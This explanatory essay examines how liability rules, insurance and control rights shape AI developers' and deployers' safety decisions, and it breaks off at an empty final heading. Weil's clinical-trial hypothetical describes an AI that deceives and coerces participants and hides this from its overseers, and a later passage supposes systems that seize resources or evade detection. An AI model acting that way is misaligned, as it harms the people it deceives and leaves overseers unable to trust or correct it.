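# How liability and risk-bearing arrangements shape safety decisions in AI deployment

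## Who gains, who loses and who decides when an AI system is deployed

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the loss may fall on the firm that trained the system, the business that deployed it, an insurer or the person harmed. Liability rules, contracts and insurance policies determine how much of the loss each of them bears. Because firms know many of these arrangements in advance, the arrangements also affect how long a firm tests a system, which safeguards it pays for and whether it launches the system at all.

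In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A firm that keeps the revenue from a launch but bears only part of the harm has a reason to launch earlier, and test less, than it would if it bore all the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI development also benefits people who pay nothing for it, so a firm that must pay for every harm but collects only part of the benefit may do too little development.

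### The chain of parties

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies that add a chatbot to deal with customers. Adding two more parties extends the example to the whole chain. A developer, a firm that trains an AI model and supplies it to others or to the public, sells access to a large language model. A software firm uses that model to build a customer-service agent, a program that answers travellers' questions and can also search for rooms, book them and change bookings by itself. A travel agency runs the agent on its website, where travellers use it to plan their trips. Both the software firm and the agency are deployers, firms that put an AI system to use in a product, service or workplace. The last party is a guesthouse that has no dealings with the agency. One night, while searching for rooms, the agent sends thousands of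 faulty requests to the guesthouse's booking server, which crashes and loses a month of reservations.

The developer earns fees from every business that uses the model, but it can lose those fees to a rival and may face lawsuits or fines. Its decisions have the widest effect because it chooses the training data, the tests, the safeguards and the release date, and it can refuse or withdraw access. Yet it may bear none of the cost of an accident. In the main version of his analysis, Tsoy assumes that only the downstream firms bear that cost, because the developer does not fully control how they further train and deploy the model. Under this assumption, the developer profits from safety only through the higher fees that a safer model commands. Tsoy finds that it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, since it does not collect the full value of that investment.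 His analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and excludes catastrophes.

The software firm earns a subscription from each agency and can lose those contracts. It decides which outside systems the agent can reach, how many requests it may send in a minute, whether a person must confirm a booking, and whether the agent keeps a log. A small firm's assets may not cover the harm its product can cause, which weakens its reason to prevent that harm.

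The agency saves on staff and can answer travellers at any hour. It decides whether to use the agent, for which tasks, and how many employees check its work. Its main exposure is to its own customers. Tsoy gives the example of a chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice to a traveller who asks about cancellation terms. The travellers gain convenience and perhaps a lower price, can lose money or a holiday, and decide only whether to book with the agency. The guesthouse owner gains nothing and can lose her server and her income. She can decide only whether to spend her own money on a sturdier server.

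Outsiders like her matter more once software can act as well as produce text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of a single purchase order placed by an agent. The order changes the vendor's books and may affect a rival's revenue and the safety of the workers who handle the goods, though none of these people took part in deciding to delegate the task. Errors can also multiply before a person notices them. In that example, the agent had placed forty orders before anyone looked.

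*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey that seeks consensus through repeated questionnaires. For most risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to the study, developers may not act on that responsibility unaided, because a developer that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. The survey records judgements about who ought to act, not how much developers actually spend on safety.

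### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

If the agent misinforms a traveller about a refund, the traveller can complain, ask for the money back, and book elsewhere next time. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that such reactions give sellers a reason to make products safer even if nobody can sue, because customers avoid products they think risky or pay less for them. In the United States, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on average in legal expenses for each dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident. The paper concludes that liability towards customers is often not worth its cost where market pressure and regulation are strong, as they tend to be for widely sold products.

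Their argument holds only if customers know the risk. Even the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, which is sceptical of product liability, has to assume that consumers are fully informed to conclude that market forces produce efficient levels of safety. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that users may not notice a harm, or may find it costly to switch suppliers. A traveller using the agency's agent for the first time can hardly judge how often it errs, so even here market pressure is only partial.

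The guesthouse owner cannot apply this pressure because she has no purchase to withhold. She is a third party, someone harmed by an AI system who neither bought it nor chose to use it. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. Weil makes the same point about AI, arguing that developers, deployers and users keep the revenue and cost savings but pass many of the costs to people without market leverage, so they spend too little on measures that protect outsiders.

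In principle, the owner could pay the agency beforehand to be careful. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* explains that potential victims of pollution can seldom make such a bargain because they are numerous and scattered, they may not know they are exposed, and negotiating for all of them may cost too much. A guesthouse would likewise have to find and bargain with every firm whose agent might reach its server.

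The distinction between customers and third parties is not always clear, and *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) reports this as an objection to Polinsky and Shavell. AI supply chains make the distinction even less clear. The traveller is a customer of the agency but not of the developer, and her annoyance affects the developer only if the agency complains to the software firm and that firm threatens to change models.

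Share prices can be used to test how much a firm's concern for its reputation protects its customers and investors, compared with third parties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examined 40 penalties that Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange announced between 2001 and January 2011. The two bodies normally published nothing until they had fixed the penalty, so the fall in the share price at the announcement, minus the fine and any compensation, gives an estimate of the firm's reputational loss. In the 26 cases where a firm had wronged its customers or investors, its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for market movements. Fines and compensation explain only about 0.3 percentage points of that fall. In the 14 cases where the firm had wronged third parties, shares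 rose by an average of 0.24%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Fourteen cases are few, and the third-party wrongs were of kinds that seldom have an identifiable victim, such as weak checks against money laundering. Environmental offences are closer to the guesthouse's situation and show a similar pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that offending companies lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, so little of the loss can be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced that result and found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data either. A VoxEU column on the British findings concluded that regulators should penalise wrongs against third parties much more heavily than wrongs against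 customers and investors.

None of these studies concerns AI firms. An agent that wrecks a stranger's server may also alarm the agency's own customers, because the same fault could delete their bookings. Their alarm would then also protect the stranger. Where customers see no danger to themselves, the evidence gives little reason to expect that protection.

### Harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace

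The guesthouse's case is easy because there is one victim, the harm happened in one night, and there is a server log. Suppose instead that the agent slows ten thousand booking sites a little, and each owner loses the price of a lunch. The total loss may be large, but no owner will hire a lawyer to recover so little. Or suppose the faulty requests corrupt bookings for the following summer, and the agency has closed by the time the guests arrive. Or suppose the log shows only the address of a rented cloud server, and the owner never learns that an AI agent was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many victims, delayed or hard to trace. If people do not connect a harm with a firm, customers cannot leave the firm over it and victims cannot sue.

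Even a victim who comes forward must show that the defendant's conduct caused her loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that to be hard when a developer, a firm that adapted the model and a user all contributed. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders lack full information about how AI companies manage risk, so the victim may be unable to identify the design choice that went wrong. A final judgment can take years or even decades. Most viable claims settle before judgment, which leaves judges with few precedents. Some harms, such as election interference, do not easily count as an injury or property damage for which anyone could claim.

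*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a record of what the agent did, and on whose authority, as a precondition for any liability rule. But the firms that would have to keep this record are the ones it might be used against. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating or documenting the risks of their own models.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a formal model in which competing deployers choose how many agents to run and how much to spend on checking them. Spending on checks depends on how far unchecked risk affects a deployer's profits, and it falls to the lowest feasible level as that exposure approaches zero. This prediction rests on assumptions about profit-seeking firms, and firms with cautious managers or nervous customers may behave differently.

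### Who pays, who insures and who may say no

Society has three levers with which to bring the decisions of developers and deployers closer to the interests of the people at risk.

Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The guesthouse owner would have to show, for instance, that a careful software firm would have capped the number of requests. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so she would not need to prove that it was careless. Weil illustrates the difference with a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court applying negligence looks at whether the driver was drunk or texting, and ordinarily does not consider whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Under strict liability, the driver also pays for harm that results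 from those choices. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the American version as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards, despite its reputation for strictness.

Insurance transfers part of a loss to an insurer in return for a premium. A liability policy covers what the insured owes to others, and it creates a risk of moral hazard, where a firm takes less care because someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this risk is typically greater under liability policies than under policies for the insured's own losses, because people who could get hurt themselves have a reason to be careful even when they are insured. Insurers can counter moral hazard by charging more to firms that neglect precautions. But their influence depends on the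 liability rules, since a firm that owes victims nothing has no liability to insure.

Control rights are powers to approve, delay or stop a deployment. A company's chief executive or board may hold them, and so may a regulator if the company needs a licence to release a model. The guesthouse owner has none, and few people outside a developer have any over its releases. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

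Scholars disagree about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation. Weil prefers liability to approval in advance, because regulators would have to agree beforehand on how dangerous a system is, and a firm has little further reason to improve the system once it is approved. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if forced to choose, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its resources and many victims will never win a case. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four factors: whether firms or authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The software firm probably knows its agent better than any official does, which favours liability for accidents on the guesthouse's scale. If the harm could be too large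 for any company to pay for, that favours requiring approval in advance.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show how a profit-seeking firm would respond to each rule. In an assessment of product liability, Hylton (2013) states that theory can supply predictions and hypotheses, but only empirical work can establish the effect on welfare. Published contracts between developers and deployers show who has promised to pay whom, though large customers may negotiate different terms privately. Statutes and bills set out duties, but courts have applied few of them to general-purpose AI.

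Most evidence on how liability affects behaviour comes from outside AI. Researchers could compare how doctors or manufacturers behaved before and after lawmakers changed their liability, but those industries had long accident records and familiar risks, which AI firms lack. Controlled experiments can isolate a single cause, but they usually involve small stakes and participants who have never run a company.

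Insurers' policies and exclusions show which AI risks they will accept and at what price, but not whether the insured firms became more careful. Reports on AI companies after accidents and lawsuits describe real safety changes, but the effect of liability is hard to isolate because these companies are usually also under pressure from journalists, regulators and their own staff. Company charters and governance documents state who has the power to stop a launch, but they can't show whether that person would use it when a delay is expensive.

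## Models of how much care one firm takes

Economists model accidents by assuming that a firm spends an amount x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. Society bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the efficient level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Some accidents still happen because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause.

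American judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand asked whether the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of the accident times the loss. In economists' version of this Hand formula, a precaution is required when it costs less than the resulting fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

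Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to third parties. A $40 million programme of testing and repairs would cut that chance to 1%. This would reduce expected harm by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is more than the programme costs, so skipping it would be negligent under the Hand formula. The expected total cost to society, including the programme, would fall from $200 million to $140 million. A further $40 million programme that cut the chance only from 1% to 0.8% would reduce expected harm by $20 million, so a reasonable developer could skip it.

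The developer in this example is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. It minimises its own costs, which include harm to outsiders only as far as the law makes it pay.

### Care and activity under the two liability rules

Under strict liability, a developer that can pay damages in full, and always has to, bears the same costs as society. It expects to pay $200 million without the tests and $140 million with them, including the cost of testing, so it runs them.

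A negligence rule leads to the same decision. If the court applies the Hand formula, a developer that skips the tests is careless and again expects to pay $200 million. A developer that runs them spends $40 million and owes nothing, even if the accident happens.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed more generally that both rules induce due care. They differ in their effect on the level of activity, meaning how much of the risky activity a firm does, if any. A careful driver owes nothing under negligence and may go for a drive on a whim, whereas strict liability makes that driver take into account the accidents that careful driving still causes.

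In the example, careful testing still leaves an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose the launch would earn the developer $90 million before the $40 million cost of testing and would benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer tests, launches and keeps $50 million, while outsiders bear the $100 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $140 million for testing and harm, which is more than the launch would earn, so it does not launch.

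The same effect reaches buyers through prices. In Shavell's example of a competitive taxi trade, careful drivers have no liability costs under negligence, so fares leave out the expected harm to pedestrians and passengers take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the amount of that expected harm, and demand falls. For an AI service, it would similarly raise the price of each task that puts outsiders at risk.

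If the victims are customers, the weakness of negligence depends on how well they judge the risk. In Shavell's restaurant example, customers eat out the right amount under negligence if they correctly judge the remaining risk of food poisoning. Under strict liability their judgement matters much less, because the price of the meal includes the expected harm and the restaurant compensates them if they fall ill.

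Strict liability has a drawback when victims can also reduce the risk. If drivers pay for every accident in which the pedestrian was careful, pedestrians will cross the road carefully but walk too much. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule restrains whichever party's activity matters more. The guesthouse owner can do little about the risk, which favours placing the loss on the firms behind the booking agent.

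These results assume that courts can tell whether a firm took due care. Shavell (2018) uses texting while driving to show what happens when they cannot. Drivers who think nobody could prove they were texting may carry on under a negligence rule, but strict liability gives them a reason to stop because they pay for the harm whether or not anyone proves they were texting. A court can probably establish whether a developer ran a standard safety evaluation, but it would have more trouble finding out how seriously the staff took a worrying result.

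In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers this problem especially serious in AI. Negligence liability pushes firms towards established safety practices, but he argues that no practices yet exist that would make highly capable systems reliably safe. A firm could follow every established practice and still run a large risk. Strict liability would give it a reason to look for better precautions, or to wait until somebody found them.

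Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could also hold back development that benefits outsiders. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting firms pass on their risks. This works if governments pay the subsidy. Suppose the launch worth $90 million to the developer also brought outsiders $80 million of benefits. Its total value of $170 million would exceed its full cost of $140 million, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it without a subsidy of at least $50 million.

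### Firms that cannot pay and firms that escape liability

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. If a developer with $2 billion causes a $10 billion accident, it loses $2 billion and the victims bear the other $8 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident at the plant could cause billions in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it should not build and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, injurers with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and care then rises with assets.

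A firm that can pay in full but often escapes liability also expects to pay less than the harm it causes. The table shows what the developer in the example would expect to pay victims under strict liability.

| Developer | Without tests | With tests | Saving from tests | Runs the $40 million tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always liable | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
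| Has $2 billion, always liable | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| Can pay in full, liable 30% of the time | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | No |
| Has $4 billion, always liable | $80 million | $40 million | $40 million | Breaks even |

The tests pay for themselves once the developer has $4 billion at stake, which is their $40 million cost divided by the one-percentage-point fall in the probability of an accident. The amount at stake is what the developer would be able to pay after an accident, multiplied by the chance that it would have to. If the tests cost $60 million and reduced the probability by the same amount, the developer would need $6 billion at stake.

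Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because due care eliminates liability instead of only making it less likely. A developer with $2 billion expects to pay $40 million in damages if it skips the tests and none if it runs them, so the break-even point falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. The developer that courts hold liable only 30% of the time would expect to pay $60 million if it skipped the tests, so it would run them too. But this advantage disappears if victims cannot persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have run these particular tests, because the developer then pays no damages either way and saves $40 million by skipping them.

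Later papers have questioned Shavell's ranking of the rules. He assumed that care takes effort but none of the injurer's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* examines care that costs money and finds more care under strict liability than under negligence. One reason the difference can matter is that when a firm goes bankrupt after paying for precautions, some of the money it spent would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the precautions cost its owners less than their full price. In the example, this correction only lowers the break-even point under strict liability from $4 billion to $3.96 billion, and negligence keeps its advantage.

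Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also conclude that negligence may produce less care than strict liability. They add that being unable to pay and escaping suit have the same effect only in the simplest model. The effects differ, for example, when a precaution reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would halve the $10 billion loss while leaving its probability at 2%. Society would save $100 million. The developer with $2 billion would save nothing, because it would lose everything in either case. The developer that can pay in full but is liable only 30% of the time would save $30 million. Limited assets therefore weaken a developer's incentive to limit the size of a disaster more than its incentive to prevent one.

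A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Full cover at a fair price would cost the $2 billion developer $200 million, and four-fifths of that would cover harm it would never have had to pay for.

### Minimum assets and multiplied damages

If firms take too little care because they have too little to lose, the law can require them to hold more assets before they start operating. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines this remedy, with compulsory insurance as the alternative for firms that lack the money. A $4 billion minimum would make the $40 million tests worthwhile for the developer, but it would not ensure the right decision about whether to launch, because others would still bear up to $6 billion of the harm. The minimum would have to be $10 billion to correct both decisions.

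Shavell points out that such a rule can also exclude firms that ought to take part. For example, a $10 billion minimum would exclude a developer that has $1 billion and a model that would bring $500 million in benefits. The developer would skip the tests and impose an expected harm of $200 million, but the launch would still leave society $300 million better off.

When a firm might escape liability, courts can correct for this by dividing damages by the chance that the firm will have to pay. If that chance is 30%, the court awards $33.3 billion for a $10 billion harm. The developer's expected liability for an accident then equals the harm, and the tests save it $100 million. In *AXRP's Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil (2024)*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan attributes this use of punitive damages to Polinsky and Shavell. He says that courts had still not adopted it decades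 later, and Weil agrees.

The multiplier also requires a firm that can pay the larger award. A developer with exactly $10 billion can pay for the harm itself but not for an award of $33.3 billion. It loses $10 billion in 30% of accidents with or without the multiplier, so its stake remains $3 billion and it still skips the tests. It would need about $13.3 billion for the multiplier to make testing worthwhile, and $33.3 billion for its stake to equal the full $10 billion harm. Minimum asset requirements may therefore need to be highest for the harms that firms are most likely to escape paying for.

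Neither remedy is practical for the largest harms. In the interview, Weil puts the upper limit of current insurance policies at around $10 billion. Filan notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. At that value, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. No minimum-asset rule could secure that much, and after a sufficiently bad catastrophe there might be no working court to award it.

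### Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making the firm pay earlier. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the firm pay for both the small harm and the catastrophic risk it ran. The second payment would be punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for the firm and any plausible insurer to pay, or would leave nobody able to sue.

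His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average harm of $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

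In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share S of the punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable risks. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total harm that the defendant could be expected to cause and pay for. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the harms the defendant can pay for. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each participant suffered 1% of the total loss. A participant whose injury was as closely linked to the catastrophic risk as the average would receive $20 million, and one whose injury was only a fifth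 as closely linked would receive $4 million.

The formula gives the right incentive only if C_T is the expected harm as estimated before deployment. Weil suggests that estimating C_T mostly means counting the compensable harm the system actually did. If the failure in the trial was almost certain to occur, the expected and actual harm are about the same. If it had a one in ten chance of occurring, an award of $2 billion would add $200 million to the firm's expected costs, and the court would have to award $20 billion to charge the firm for the full risk.

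The proposal can restore the missing incentive for the developer with $2 billion in assets. That developer would leave $8 billion of a possible $10 billion harm unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $160 million without the tests and $80 million with them. Suppose that smaller accidents of a related kind are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, with a chance of 20% without the tests and 10% with them. A court could then recover the missing amount by awarding $800 million in punitive damages after each smaller accident, which the developer can afford. Leaving aside ordinary compensation for the smaller accidents, the developer's expected payments become $200 million without the tests and $100 million with them, so the tests save the developer as much as they save society.

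In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil contrasts his plan with a position that the AI developer Anthropic took in 2024. In a letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic supported holding a developer liable if its safety plan fell short of best practice and a catastrophe followed. In the model's terms, this is negligence combined with a loss that the firm cannot pay in full. It gives a firm some reason to follow best practice but no reason to go beyond it, and little reason to worry about how far the harm might exceed the firm's assets.

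Weil was still presenting the proposal in early 2026. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine it with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Whether courts could estimate the risk

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and the award depends heavily on that estimate. If the jury in the clinical-trial case chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and if it chose 2%, they would be $20 billion. Experts' estimates of AI risk span a wider range than this.

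Weil suggests that technical evaluations could narrow the range. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and the chance that a capable system would. In his example, these chances are 10% and 2%, which give 0.2% when multiplied. The total expected harm from all the routes examined is a lower bound, because evaluators may have missed some.

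The court would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person should have seen it when the firm trained or deployed the system, so the accident alone cannot prove that the risk was high. Weil would allow the accident as evidence of what the firm knew or should have known, but he admits that juries must avoid reading too much into it.

He responds to the objection that juries will get the number wrong by arguing that regulators have the same problem, and face it before anyone has seen the system fail. He adds that regulators must also know which precautions work, while a court applying strict liability can leave that to the firm. This is a good reply to those who would rely on detailed regulation instead, though a regulator can decide that a risk is unacceptable without attaching a dollar value to it.

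His other answer is that juries need not be accurate in each case. As long as they do not err systematically in one direction, a firm will expect to pay roughly the right amount. This holds only for a firm that can pay any award, because bankruptcy limits what a firm pays when a jury awards too much. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. A firm with $2 billion in assets would expect to pay only $1.1 billion, the average of $200 million and $2 billion.

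Fixed rules would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula in which damages rise with the number of listed warning signs that an accident matches. Weil finds the weights arbitrary and doubts that courts could judge each sign with a simple yes or no. He would accept a statutory formula that tracked the risk well, but in the 2024 interview he thought the technical work was not yet advanced enough to produce one.

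### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, both far worse than ordinary carelessness. A developer that took every known precaution could therefore be strictly liable for the victims' losses but owe no punitive damages. Weil adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that he knows of no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never occurred.

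The size of the awards is another obstacle. In the clinical-trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. Weil acknowledges that courts have resisted high multiples but notes that some precedents allow them.

He argues that the purpose of punitive damages supports his plan. If they are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little, they should depend on whether the firm would otherwise pay too little, which can happen without malice. But he recognises that many lawyers see punitive damages as expressing society's disapproval, and on that view it is odd to punish a firm that was not even careless.

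Weil does not expect courts to make these changes by themselves. State legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and he thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving firms clear notice of what they could owe. He leaves open whether the Supreme Court would accept that. Under a statute, firms would also know the rule before the first accident, while courts can only announce a rule once a case reaches them. Until a legislature acts, the malice requirement alone would block most of the awards his proposal depends on.

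### Whether a near miss comes first

The proposal cannot deter a catastrophe that arrives without smaller accidents before it. Weil concedes this but points out that the smaller accidents need not happen. A firm that thinks they are likely has a reason to prevent them, and if it succeeds, it may never pay anything.

How likely near misses must be depends on how much a firm and its insurer can pay. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, or $10 trillion using his figure of $10 billion for that loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion. To charge for a $1 trillion catastrophe, a court would then have to award $100 billion after each near miss, ten times what an insurer would cover.

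Nobody knows the true ratio for advanced AI. Filan suggests that a system may be either harmless or capable enough to do great damage without being caught. Weil replies that some dangerous systems will reveal themselves because they pursue narrow or short-term goals and do not try to avoid detection, as in the clinical trial. Others may try to seize resources and fail. He considers these cases plausible but says he does not know how common they would be.

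Firms might also learn to prevent small accidents while leaving the large risk in place. Suppose the developer with $2 billion could cut the chance of a near miss from 20% to 1% by training the model not to misbehave in minor matters, with no effect on the 2% chance of catastrophe. To charge it for the same risk, the court would have to award $16 billion after each near miss, and the developer could pay only $2 billion of that. Its expected payments would fall by $140 million, compared with $100 million for the tests that make the model safer.

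Weil acknowledged this danger in an online discussion of his proposal. He answered that his formula reduces punitive damages when preventing the small harm would do little to prevent the large one. This keeps courts from rewarding the wrong precaution when they can measure that link. Where the link is weak, however, courts can award little in punitive damages, and the firm again faces a catastrophe it could never pay for. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring developers to get official approval before release, as is done for new medicines.

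## Models of the decision to release: large gains, limited losses and rivals

A developer deciding whether to launch compares what it might earn with what it might have to pay, and limited liability caps the possible loss but not the possible gain. Shareholders do not personally owe a company's debts, so they keep the profit if a launch succeeds but lose only what the company owned if the launch causes more harm than the company can pay for.

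The owners' position resembles an option, a contract that lets its holder buy something, such as a share, at a fixed price. The holder buys if the share is worth more than that price, keeping the difference, and otherwise loses only what the option cost. Similarly, if a company owns A, earns G from a launch and causes harm H, its owners end up with A + G − H or with nothing, whichever is larger.

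### A launch with a 20% chance of disaster

Suppose a launch earns the developer $3 billion and has a 20% chance of causing $20 billion in harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $4 billion, so the launch has an expected net loss to society of $1 billion. A developer with $2 billion in prior assets can pay at most $5 billion in damages, its assets plus the launch earnings. It expects to pay 20% of that, or $1 billion, so it expects to gain $2 billion and launches. Outsiders expect to lose $3 billion after compensation.

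A launch under limited liability, like an option on a share, is worth more to its holder when the outcome is more volatile. In each row of the table below, the launch earns $3 billion and causes an expected $4 billion of harm, so society loses $1 billion on average. Only the size and probability of the harm differ between rows.

| Possible harm | Probability | Developer expects to pay | Developer's expected gain |
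|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 80% | $4 billion | −$1 billion |
| $20 billion | 20% | $1 billion | +$2 billion |
| $200 billion | 2% | $0.1 billion | +$2.9 billion |

The developer turns down the launch that will probably do moderate harm and prefers the one that could do the most damage. The $20 billion risk would deter it only if it already had at least $12 billion in assets, and the $200 billion risk only if it had at least $147 billion. A company that expects large profits from later products has more to lose than its current assets, because its shareholders would also lose those profits if it went bankrupt. A start-up that is running out of money has less to lose.

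The developer may also face a rival. If it waits and does more testing, the chance of harm falls to 5%, but the rival wins some of the developer's customers and the gain falls to $1 billion. The developer could then lose at most $3 billion, so it expects to gain $0.85 billion by waiting. It expects $2 billion from launching now, so it still launches. A fully liable developer would wait, because it would expect to lose $1 billion by launching now and to break even by waiting.

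Limited liability alone would not cause the early launch. If waiting did not reduce the $3 billion gain, the developer with $2 billion would expect $2.75 billion from waiting and would wait. It launches early only if the delay reduces the gain by more than about $0.8 billion.

The example includes only this developer's gain. It leaves out the benefits to users, the rival's profits from the customers it wins, and the harm the rival may cause. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model first, outsiders benefit little from the developer's delay.

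### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, here a number between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

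A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability will choose a safety level of only 0.3, because if it chose more, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. With five teams, the average lead is one-sixth and the average chance of disaster is five-sixths.

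If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Ignorance makes the race safer because no team knows that it has only a narrow lead to protect. This result suggests a drawback to proposals that AI companies publish more about what their systems can do, although publication may have benefits that the model leaves out.

These results do not depend on limited liability. The winner suffers from a disaster as much as anyone else and still takes too few precautions, because it would otherwise lose the race. Making the winner pay damages would change nothing, since it already loses everything in a disaster. Lower enmity would help, because a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes full precautions once e falls to 0.3. Enmity might fall that far if the teams had agreed to share the winner's gains.

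The race model assumes that a single release decides the outcome. So far, AI companies have released many models and shared the market, and a company that comes second with one model can still sell the next. The race model therefore fits a contest for a decisive technological lead better than it fits ordinary product launches.

Competition can increase safety when accidents are frequent and costly to the firm that has them. In Tsoy's model of businesses that buy access to the same AI model, accidents raise a business's cost of serving each customer. A business that reduces its accidents can win sales from competitors, so competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. But this happens only if each business bears the cost of its own accidents, a condition the $20 billion example does not meet.

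### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove disastrous

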